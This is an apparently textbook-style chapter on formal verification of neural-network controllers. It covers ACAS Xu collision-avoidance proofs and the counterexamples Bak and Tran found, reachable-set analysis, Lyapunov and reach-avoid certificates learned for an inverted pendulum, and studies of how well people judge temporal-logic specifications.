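$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

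Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in that range with $y > 1$, in each combination of states:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | $y = x$ |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | $y = -x$ |
| active | active | only 0 | $y = 0$ |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | $y = 0$ |

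Within each row everything is linear, so a standard method for linear constraints can decide whether a counterexample exists. None of the four rows contains one, which completes the proof for every input between −1 and 1. Testing could not cover all these inputs because there are infinitely many.

Each additional unit doubles the number of combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has $2^{300}$ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

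Reluplex avoids most of the splitting. It starts with a solution that may break the rule for some units and tries to repair them one at a time, splitting a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tracks the range of each unit's input. For example, if $x$ is known to lie between 0.2 and 1, $h_1$ must be active and $h_2$ inactive, so neither needs splitting. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others, but property 1 still took 1.5 million splits.

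Reluplex uses rounded numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and kept it small, but they acknowledge that this does not make the results strictly sound.

### A property that applies too late

Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks tested, but the property does not guarantee that aircraft avoid a head-on near collision. The aircraft in property 3 are at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they come within 500 feet of each other, the usual definition of a near mid-air collision, in less than 0.7 seconds, even when the network gives the required advice. In that time, a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by two degrees and moves it sideways by less than 15 feet.

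Property 5 applies even later, when aircraft are at the same altitude and 250 to 400 feet apart, which is already a near mid-air collision.

The proofs are still useful for their purpose, which was to check that the networks give sensible answers throughout a region and not just at the points somebody had sampled. Katz and colleagues did not present them as proof that aircraft stay apart, and suggested that as future work. Somebody who reads only "formally verified" could easily miss the difference. The requirement on the whole flight is

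$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\rho < 500 \wedge \tau = 0)$$

Whether a trajectory satisfies this formula depends on dozens of successive pieces of advice and on how the aircraft moves in response to each.

### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that formula for the closed loop. Their assumptions favour the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship carries out each turn exactly and immediately. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, at the edge of the system's range. The ownship can fly at any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200.

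Their method puts a rounding step in front of the networks. At the coarsest setting, positions are rounded to cells of 500 feet, speeds to bands of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. All states in the same cell then get the same advice, and the verifier can find that advice by running the network once. The verifier does not have to reason about ReLUs, so the method works for any kind of network with few enough inputs.

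The search starts from the collisions, which Bak and Tran divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group it does the following:

1. Take the last piece of advice, say a strong right turn, and compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The equations of motion make this exact.
2. Run the networks on every cell in that earlier set, and discard the cells where the advice would have been something else.
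3. Repeat from the cells that remain.

If no cells remain, no flight leads to that group of collisions. If the search reaches a state outside the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. The search used to build the water tank's shield also worked backwards from violations, but it looked for states in which no action was safe, whereas here the networks have already chosen the actions.

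A collision found this way occurs in the system with rounding, so Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks. If the original system avoids the collision, they halve the size of the cells and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof that a rounded system is safe or with a real collision in the original. A proof for the rounded system does not apply to the original, though an engineer could add the rounding step to the aircraft's software.

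### The encounters it found

The search found a collision in less than a minute, and the original system collided too.

The most worrying case is an intruder that approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. The ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path, and from the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. Instead, the system advises a right turn when they are 54,500 feet apart and keeps the ownship turning for nearly a minute, which takes it back into the intruder's path and leaves the two aircraft 254 feet apart.

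In another encounter, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the aircraft still get within 309 feet. In a third, lasting 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, so the angle $\theta$ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees even though the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran think this jump in the network's input is the likely cause.

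Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it was unsafe again. They also found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, with a final separation of 498.5 feet, which is 1.5 feet below the 500-foot limit.

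The analysis checks for collisions only once a second, so even the successful proof does not strictly exclude a near miss between checks. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second, for example, cross the whole danger zone in half a second. The search would probably catch a slightly shifted version of such an encounter, since it covers every starting distance. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

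The formula may also be too strict, because no system can keep a slow aircraft away from a faster one that is steering to hit it. Safety analysts therefore often compare the number of near collisions in simulation with and without the system. As Bak and Tran note, a system can do very well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened otherwise. A better requirement for the tail chase might be "never cause a near collision that flying straight on would have avoided". This requirement compares two flights, so a formula about a single trajectory cannot express it unless the model simulates both.

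### Reachable sets and growing errors

The states from which a closed loop ends in a collision form a *backward reachable set*. Most verification tools for neural controllers compute *forward reachable sets* instead. They start from a set of initial states and compute all the states the robot could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for that many steps.

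The exact sets soon become too complicated to compute, so the tools enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes, a technique called *over-approximation*. If a box contains no unsafe state, this still proves safety, because every state the robot can reach is inside the box. The check is inconclusive if the box does contain an unsafe state, since the robot may never be able to reach it.

The network with two units shows where the extra space comes from. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges gives a $y$ between 0 and 2, although the true maximum is 1, because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never both positive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes more elaborate shapes that keep some of these relationships and so give tighter bounds. A tool can also split the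 input range. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, then $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1. The same bound holds when $x$ is between 0 and 1.

In a closed loop, each step starts from the enlarged result of the step before. Suppose the intruder could be anywhere in a square 100 feet wide, and the ownship is making a strong turn. Seen from the ownship, the square rotates by 3 degrees every second. An upright box drawn around the rotated square is 5 per cent wider than the square. If each second's box is drawn around the previous one, the box is about 2,000 feet wide after a minute, although the true set of positions is still a 100-foot square. Shapes that can rotate avoid this error, but any error in enclosing the network's output is carried forward in the same way. Once the set is large enough to include states with different advice, the tool has to follow each possibility.

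Bak and Tran avoided this by computing the motion exactly and running the networks on individual cells. For a pair of fixed speeds, their search took a minute on 128 processors, or about two hours of processor time. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler collision avoidance system, with smaller networks and the same fixed speeds, took 227 hours.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

Two annual competitions track the progress of such methods. One, VNN-COMP, covers properties of single network outputs, like the ten properties above. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 3,618 problems. The 2026 problems still include the ACAS Xu properties,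 but a tool now gets 116 seconds for each, whereas the original runs sometimes took days.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |

VGG16 is ten thousand times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but the properties checked on it are much narrower. They cover small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel, while property 7 covers every position and speed in the system's range. A small change leaves most units in the same state, so the verifier has far fewer units to split into cases.

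The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds quickly on graphics processors and combines this with splitting. Bak and a colleague had an AI coding tool write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Verifiers can have bugs, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. One benchmark consists of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that claim to have proved a property that is false.

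The other competition, a category of ARCH-COMP, deals with closed loops, and its problems are much smaller. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to twelve systems with at most 12 state variables, over periods from under a second to 40 seconds. One tool, CORA, proved in 33 seconds that a simulated quadcopter reaches its target height and stays there within five seconds of flight. For a cart balancing a pole, CORA succeeded only after the range of each of the four starting values was cut to 40 per cent of its original size, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original starting set. For a spacecraft that must slow down as it approaches another, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set "explodes over time" and CORA could not give an answer. Verification time also depended on how the controller was trained. CORA needed 412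 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller and 2 seconds for one trained to be robust. The next section discusses this kind of training further.

One of the twelve systems, related to ACAS Xu, advises aircraft to climb or descend. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending, and the two will meet horizontally in 25 seconds. The specification requires them to stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for the first ten seconds. CORA proved this for some rates of descent and disproved it for others, in a fraction of a second each. Neither result establishes whether the aircraft nearly collide, because the proofs stop 15 seconds before the aircraft meet, and in the other cases the system still has at least that long to restore the separation. This hardly matters for comparing tools, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who took "verified" to mean that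 the flight is safe.

### Transformer and diffusion policies

The models that control robot arms from camera images are far beyond these limits. A vision-language-action model such as $\pi_{0.5}$ has billions of parameters, while the vision transformer benchmark uses networks cut down to two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle them. Transformers are also harder to verify because they multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, so fixing every ReLU as active or inactive no longer makes the network linear.

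A *diffusion policy* produces an action by passing random numbers through a network several times. A verifier would have to follow every pass for every action in the run, and each pass would add a little more over-approximation. It would also have to cover the random numbers as additional inputs. Neither competition includes a diffusion policy.

Bak and Tran's rounding does not help with images either. Even if rounding left only two options for each of an image's 150,528 values, the verifier would have to run the network on $2^{150528}$ images.

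A closed-loop proof also needs a model of what the camera will see. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that supplies one for a taxiing aircraft. A second neural network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs, which is manageable. The result holds only for images the generator can produce, and a real camera may well produce others.

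### Searching for failures instead

Falsification needs only a simulator and a specification, so it works for policies of any size. ACAS Xu shows that finding failures depends heavily on how one searches. Developers had tested the original networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, and estimated the probability of a near collision at about one in ten thousand. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under their own idealised assumptions, with random starting conditions. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when one was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude. In such encounters, about 93 batches in 100 would contain no collisions.

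The random runs also missed the more surprising failures. In 150 million encounters with changing altitude, no ownship faster than 343 feet per second had a collision, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. Dismissing such encounters as too rare to matter is reasonable when estimating overall risk, but less so if the aircraft regularly flies at that speed.

For a large policy, nobody can work backwards from a collision as Bak and Tran did, but a forward search guided by robustness is still possible. For aircraft at the same altitude, the robustness is the smallest distance between them minus 500 feet. The search works best when small changes in the starting conditions change the robustness only slightly. A failure like the one caused by the jump from −180 to 180 degrees is harder to find this way, because the robustness of encounters with similar starting conditions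 may not indicate it.

A better search cannot make up for the wrong specification. A program that looked for violations of property 3 in the 42 networks would never find one, because Reluplex has proved that there are none. When Bak and Tran used the formula for the whole flight, they found a collision within a minute.

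## An inverted pendulum: learning a controller together with a proof

Katz and colleagues and Bak and Tran checked networks that engineers had trained without planning to prove anything about them. An alternative is to train the controller together with a *certificate*, a function of the state whose properties prove that the controller is safe or reaches its goal. Each property concerns a single moment or a single step, so the verifier doesn't have to follow a whole trajectory. This keeps errors from building up from step to step and lets the proof cover unlimited time.

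The standard test is the inverted pendulum, a rod with a weight at the top and a motor at the hinge below. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle $\theta$ from upright in radians and the angular velocity $\omega$. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a weight of $m = 0.15$ kg on a rod of length $l = 0.5$ m, with

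$$\dot\omega = \frac{mgl\sin\theta + \tau - 0.1\,\omega}{ml^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the motor's torque and the last term in the numerator is friction. Without the motor, the pendulum falls over.

### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ gives every state a number, rather like an energy, and has to meet three conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $V = 0$ when the pendulum is upright and still | the goal is the lowest point |
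| $V > 0$ in every other state | no other state is as low |
| $V$ falls along every trajectory until the goal | the pendulum always moves downhill |

Because $V$ keeps falling and cannot drop below zero, the pendulum must approach the upright position, provided it stays where the conditions hold.

Finding such a function takes some work even for a simple controller. Suppose the motor cancels gravity and friction and adds a gentle push back, so that $\dot\omega = -\theta - \omega$. The obvious candidate is $\theta^2 + \omega^2$, which changes at the rate $-2\omega^2$. That rate is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily at rest, even if it is leaning over, so the third condition fails. A different mixture works:

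$$V = 1.5\,\theta^2 + \theta\omega + \omega^2, \qquad \dot V = -\theta^2 - \omega^2$$

Suppose a verifier has checked these conditions only where $\theta$ and $\omega$ are both between −1 and 1. A pendulum that starts at $\theta = \omega = 0.9$ is inside this square, but it swings past $\theta = 1$ before it turns back, and the proof does not cover what happens there. The proof covers every start with $V$ below 0.83, the lowest value on the edge of the square. Since $V$ can only fall, a pendulum that starts below 0.83 never reaches the edge. This set of starting states is called a certified *region of attraction*, and researchers usually compare methods by its size.

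### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* $B$ separates the states that the robot can reach from the unsafe ones. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $B \ge 0$ in every starting state | the robot starts on the safe side |
| $B < 0$ in every unsafe state | the unsafe states are all on the other side |
| $B$ is rising wherever $B = 0$ | the robot cannot cross the boundary |

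For the pendulum above, suppose $\theta$ and $\omega$ start between −0.4 and 0.4, and leaning by a radian or more is unsafe. Then $B = 0.8 - V$ is a barrier function. $V$ is at most 0.56 at the start and at least 1.25 in the unsafe states, so $B$ is positive at the start and negative in the unsafe states. On the boundary, where $B = 0$, $B$ rises because $V$ falls.

A barrier function generally has to rise only on its boundary, so it doesn't prove that the pendulum will ever become upright. Here the controller itself satisfies the third condition, whereas the run-time filters described earlier enforce a similar condition by changing the controller's actions.

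### The learner and the verifier

When the controller is a neural network, no general formula gives $V$. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, learn the controller and $V$ together in a loop:

1. The learner adjusts both functions on a sample of states. It pays a penalty for each state $x$ where $V$ is negative or rising, and for any value other than 0 at the goal: $\max(0, -V(x)) + \max(0, \dot V(x)) + V(0)^2$.
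2. The verifier searches the whole region, not just the sample, for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If the verifier finds one, this counterexample joins the training data and the loop starts again. If it proves that there is none, the controller and the proof are finished.

For the same simple controller, the learner might propose $V = 2\theta^2 + \omega^2$. The verifier could return the state $\theta = 0.5$, $\omega = 0.25$, where $V$ increases at a rate of 0.125. The learner then incurs a penalty of 0.125 for that state until it changes $V$ or the controller. Adding $\theta\omega$ to $V$ changes the rate there to −0.19.

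The verifier, dReal, allows for a small numerical tolerance, so some of its counterexamples are spurious. These only add training states. When dReal reports that no counterexample exists, that result is reliable.

For the pendulum, learning took 25.5 seconds and checking took 0.6 seconds. For balancing two linked rods, learning took 6,000 seconds and checking took 458 seconds. Across four systems, Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller designed for a linear approximation of the system. In their simulations, many trajectories also left a region that an older, polynomial-based method had computed for the pendulum.

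The learner started from the linear-quadratic regulator, because starting from a random controller rarely produces a useful result. Ledesma Martin and Pauli likewise begin by training their network to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator.

Later methods make the verifier's job smaller. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) finds counterexamples with a cheap gradient search and runs the expensive verifier only once, after training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli build the first two conditions into the network. Their best design computes $V$ as half the squared distance between a network's outputs for the current state and for the goal. The network can shrink distances by at most half and stretch them by at most a factor of two, so

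$$0.125\,\|x\|^2 \;\le\; V(x) \;\le\; 2\,\|x\|^2$$

whatever its weights are, and only the third condition needs checking. On the pendulum, this design passed the verifier in the first round with all five random seeds, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli checked angles and speeds between −12 and 12, a square with an area of 576. The average certified region had an area of 132 with their new design, 40 with an ordinary network, and 60 with a simple quadratic function. Checking further rings around the square, without retraining, raised the new design's average to 821. On a second system, a vehicle that follows a circular path, the quadratic function ended up with the largest region. They did not compare their results with *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), which reports a region of 505 for a pendulum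 with the same relative torque limit and a square of the same size. Their design therefore seems to make training more dependable, but it does not give the largest regions.

Both Chang and colleagues and Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small area around the upright position, where $V$ falls too slowly for reliable numerical checks, so their proofs don't show that the pendulum settles exactly upright. This may not matter on a real machine, whose sensors are imprecise, but such exceptions affect what counts as a success. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier methods on 51 systems. The methods certified 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of those certificates passed a check that allowed no exceptions.

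### When the wind blows: reach-avoid certificates

Random disturbances rule out a Lyapunov function in the strict sense, because a gust can always push $V$ up for a moment. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, require $V$ to fall only on average. Their certificate proves that, with probability at least $p$, the robot reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one:

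| Condition | With $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|
| $V \ge 0$ everywhere | the same |
| $V \le 1$ in every starting state | the same |
| $V \ge 1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state | at least 20 |
| Outside the target, wherever $V \le 1/(1-p)$, the expected value after one step is at most $V - \varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ | applies wherever $V$ is at most 20 |

To become unsafe, the robot has to get from a value of at most 1 to a value of at least 20, although the average change at every step is downwards. A gambler with £1 who plays only fair or unfavourable games, and never goes into debt, has the same problem. If the gambler stops on reaching £20 and the probability of getting there is $q$, the average final sum is at least $20q$. That average cannot exceed the £1 that the gambler started with, so

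$$20q \le 1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q \le 0.05$$

The robot could still fail by never reaching either the target or level 20. The fourth condition rules this out. Each step lowers the expected value by at least $\varepsilon$, and the value starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative. The robot therefore takes at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average to reach the target or level 20, or 100 steps if $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and is certain to reach one of them eventually. It reaches level 20 first with probability at most 0.05, so it reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.95.

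For $p = 1$, the unsafe level would be infinite, so the method cannot prove success with probability 1 if any unsafe states exist. Without a target and with $\varepsilon = 0$, the conditions become those of a barrier function for random systems.

The fourth condition has to hold in infinitely many states. The verifier checks it only at the points of a grid, but requires a slightly larger fall there. The extra amount depends on the grid spacing and on how steeply $V$, the policy and the robot's motion can change between points. With a spacing of 0.001 and a combined steepness of 85, for example, the expected value has to fall by more than 0.085 at every grid point. Steeper networks need a finer grid, so training also penalizes steepness.

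In the pendulum experiment, the pendulum starts within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of upright, with an angular velocity of at most 0.3, and has to bring both numbers within 0.2. It is unsafe if it leans by more than 0.6 radians and is still falling outwards. Random noise disturbs both the angle and the speed at every step. Žikelić and colleagues trained each policy with ordinary reinforcement learning first, then gave the loop up to three hours. They compared the result with an earlier certificate that proves only that the robot arrives, from which they derived a safety bound afterwards:

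| Task | Earlier certificate | Reach-avoid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple two-state system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | failed | 90.4% |

These are proved lower bounds, and the policies may succeed far more often. A bound of 92.1 per cent means the pendulum's certificate reached a level of about 12.7 in the unsafe states, short of the 20 needed for 95 per cent. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) proves a bound of 95 per cent on a harder task, in which a motor with limited torque swings the pendulum up from near the bottom while avoiding high speeds and full rotations. That controller succeeded every time in simulation.

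Žikelić and colleagues also tried to certify policies after only a fifth of the usual preliminary training. They failed on all three tasks when they fixed the policy and trained only the certificate. Letting the loop change the policy as well gave bounds of 96.7 per cent on the simple system and 80.9 per cent on the obstacle task, but they still failed on the pendulum. The reward in the preliminary training already encoded the target and the unsafe region, so a reward based on the right specification was not enough for a proof. But these policies were poor at the start, and a fully trained one might have been certified unchanged.

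### Training networks that are easier to verify

An engineer can also keep the usual verification tools and train a network that suits them. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots with imprecise sensors. Its method passes a whole set of possible sensor readings through the policy, rather than one state at a time as in ordinary training. The set contains every reading the sensors might give, and the method computes a second set that encloses all the resulting actions. Training then aims to increase the reward while shrinking the set of actions.

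If a pendulum's angle reading can be off by 0.1 radians either way, the torque from a policy that adds 10 newton-metres per radian can vary by 2 newton-metres, compared with 0.4 for a policy that adds 2 newton-metres per radian. With the smaller range, a verifier has fewer possible motions to enclose at each step, so its over-approximation grows more slowly.

Wendl and colleagues could verify policies trained this way for sensor errors up to nine times larger than they could for policies with standard training. They also tested *adversarial training*, which exposes the policy to individual disturbances chosen to be as harmful as possible. These policies resisted the attacks used in training, but their proved worst-case performance was no better than that of standard policies. On a navigation task, all four verification tools could handle the set-trained policy, while two of them failed on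 the standard one.

The drawback is that the trained controllers are more cautious. One version of the method produced a drone controller that climbed or descended to its target height more slowly, and this version can do worse than standard training when sensor errors are small. The proofs cover only a few seconds, three for the pendulum, because they come from forward reachable sets rather than a certificate. The training itself guarantees nothing, so an engineer still has to verify each trained policy.

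### Turning the network into a program

Some earlier researchers avoided verifying a neural network by replacing it with a program. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate neural-network policies. A tree consists of simple tests, such as "if the pole leans right and is still falling, push right", so a verifier can check one branch at a time. The researchers proved that one tree kept a pole balanced on a cart, and that another never lost a simplified version of the video game Pong.

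But the proof covers only the program, which may do worse than the network wherever the two disagree. So in 2019, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues kept the network in control and used a verified program as its shield. Most of the later methods in this section check the network directly.

Cao and colleagues have returned to short, readable controllers, this time without a network to imitate. A language model proposes both the controller and the certificate as formulas. In one example with two state variables, the robot starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The language model proposed the barrier function $B = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, whose boundary is a circle between the two regions, and the controller

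$$u_0 = -\frac{x_1}{1+x_1^2}, \qquad u_1 = -\frac{x_2}{1+x_2^2}$$

Automatic solvers quickly confirmed that the controller respects its limits and that $B$ has the right sign in the starting and unsafe states. They ran out of time on the third barrier condition, which involves a cosine. A language model then proved it in the proof-checking language Lean on its third attempt. The proof shows that $B$ rises at a rate of more than 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

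The system certified 81 of 105 test problems. It solved 63 with a single proposal and no feedback, and corrections from the solvers and from Lean accounted for the other 18. The Lean proofs use the exact conditions and leave out no area around the goal.

### Beyond two numbers

A grid with 1,000 points along each axis has a million points for the pendulum and $10^{18}$ for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, whose state has six numbers. Other verification methods avoid a uniform grid, but they also slow down as the number of state variables grows. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), checking that $V$ falls took less than a second for the pendulum and between five and ten hours for a robot arm, even on a graphics processor.

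Training works on larger systems than verification does. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) produced working controllers for a drone with twelve state variables, for which earlier methods could not estimate a region of attraction. But its verifier scaled poorly to higher dimensions, and for three six-variable systems most of the evidence came from tests rather than proofs.

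All these proofs also depend on a description of how the robot moves. The simple controller from the start of this section cancels gravity exactly, assuming the pendulum weighs 0.15 kg. If the real weight is 10 per cent higher, the part of gravity left uncancelled is stronger than the controller's gentle push back towards upright, and the pendulum sinks away from upright despite the proof. A stiffer controller would tolerate a larger error. Engineers can also require the conditions to hold for a range of weights or disturbances, but someone has to choose that range.

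Sometimes the model is itself a neural network. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) trained one to approximate the pendulum's motion and proved stability for the approximation. In simulation, the controller also worked with the original equations, but the proof did not cover them. The same gap would exist for a verification problem that Ladner and colleagues describe, in which a small network models a drone's motion. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) instead computes a controller from recorded data and proves that it holds an iron ball at a chosen height, in a system with only three state variables.

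The specifications are also simple, since these certificates prove that a robot avoids a region, reaches one, or both. The office patrol does not fit directly because it has to visit two rooms again and again. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) splits longer tasks into reach-avoid steps, each with its own policy and certificate. The guarantee weakens with each step, and a patrol that never ends has infinitely many. Even two steps that each succeed with probability 0.95 both succeed with probability of only about 0.90.

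A reach-avoid certificate also covers the robot only until it reaches the target. The pendulum of Žikelić and colleagues satisfies its specification once it comes within 0.2 radians of upright at a low enough speed, and the proof would still be valid if it fell over a second later. An engineer who wants it to stay up has to specify that before training, because the learner's penalties depend on the starting, target and unsafe regions. With a Lyapunov function, by contrast, the engineer fixes the goal in advance but learns only at the end which starting states the proof covers. If the pendulum has to recover from a lean of 40 degrees, somebody still has to check that the certified region includes those states.

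## A capture-the-flag study: can people tell whether a specification is right?

A certificate proves that a controller meets its specification. Checking whether the specification matches what people want is a separate task, which engineers call *validation*. No proof can fully settle that question, because the answer depends partly on what people have in mind. Many researchers assume that people can judge the match by reading the formula, since it is short and every symbol has a fixed meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested that assumption on 62 adults.

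### Thirty cases each

Each participant saw the starting layout of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, together with an STL specification that restricted how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to reach a flag and return to its home region while avoiding any red players, who never moved. There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
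- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

Here is a made-up case of the same kind. Suppose a blue player starts at home, and the specification is

$$\mathsf{F}_{[0,20]}\,\text{at flag} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\text{at home}$$

The third answer is correct because the player is already at home at step 0, so a plan that goes to the flag and stays there also satisfies the specification. A reader who pictures the player fetching the flag and carrying it home will overlook this plan and approve the specification.

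After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. The specification appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Participants earned more for each correct answer.

On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33 per cent. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50 per cent.

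### Approving too easily

Participants judged valid specifications correctly significantly more often than not, but they misjudged specifications that allowed blue to lose significantly more often than they got them right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, without considering the other plans the specification allowed. For a robot, approving a bad specification is worse than rejecting a good one, because the fault passes into training and verification, while a mistaken rejection only takes some of an engineer's time.

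The format made no significant difference. Participants preferred the English text but were not measurably better at judging it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder to judge either, although the range of lengths was narrow.

Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods. Greater familiarity was weakly correlated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28), but some of the thirteen did badly. This group was very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

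Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. Of the 25 that made this claim about people, three cited social science to support it. None of the 25 had asked anyone but its own authors to interpret the specifications.

The experiment is limited because most participants were laypeople who had just learned the notation, and the task was an artificial game. Engineers on a real project have weeks, a simulator and colleagues who know the machine. The task was unusual even for the thirteen participants trained in formal methods, since people with that training seldom check specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues decline to predict from their results how well people would validate a real robot. The study is good evidence against the claim that anyone can read a formula and see what it permits, but much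 weaker evidence about how a trained team with good software would do.

### Asking people to show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), a team that included Siu, then tried to make people check specifications more actively. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, they had 55 participants each judge ten specifications for a similar game as either "valid" or "invalid". The player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player.

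One group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The others first had to draw evidence on the grid, either three trajectories that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program rejected any trajectory that violated the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% | 20 minutes |
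| Drew trajectories | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew trajectories, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The differences between the groups were not significant. The experiment rules out a large benefit but could have missed a modest one, because each group had about 15 people after excluding those who gave up.

The drawings help explain why the extra work achieved so little. In the group without feedback, a third of the trajectories violated the specification they were meant to satisfy. But when the specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with trajectories that satisfied it. These participants understood the constraints well enough to draw three winning trajectories within them, but didn't notice that the constraints also allowed a losing one.

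One participant had a better method, a manual form of falsification in which they imagined that the robot was trying to lose. The bias towards approving specifications did not clearly reappear in this study, where people did about equally well on valid and invalid ones.

### Exactly one dose

People also make mistakes when they write formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a talk in which a roboticist's introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers with some experience of LTL. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23 to 24 per cent wrong and the researchers 15 per cent. When translating English into LTL, the students got 47 per cent wrong and the researchers 28 per cent.

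Some misreadings came up again and again:

| Misreading | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaving out an "always" | writing G(x → y) for "once x happens, y holds for ever", which needs G(x → G y) |
| Forgetting that "until" must end | thinking that p U q is true if p holds for ever and q never comes |
| Treating "until" as a switch | thinking that p U q requires p to stop when q starts |
| Choosing the wrong step | writing x ∧ y for "x, and then y at the next step" |
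| Tying "eventually" to the first occasion | the dose formula below |

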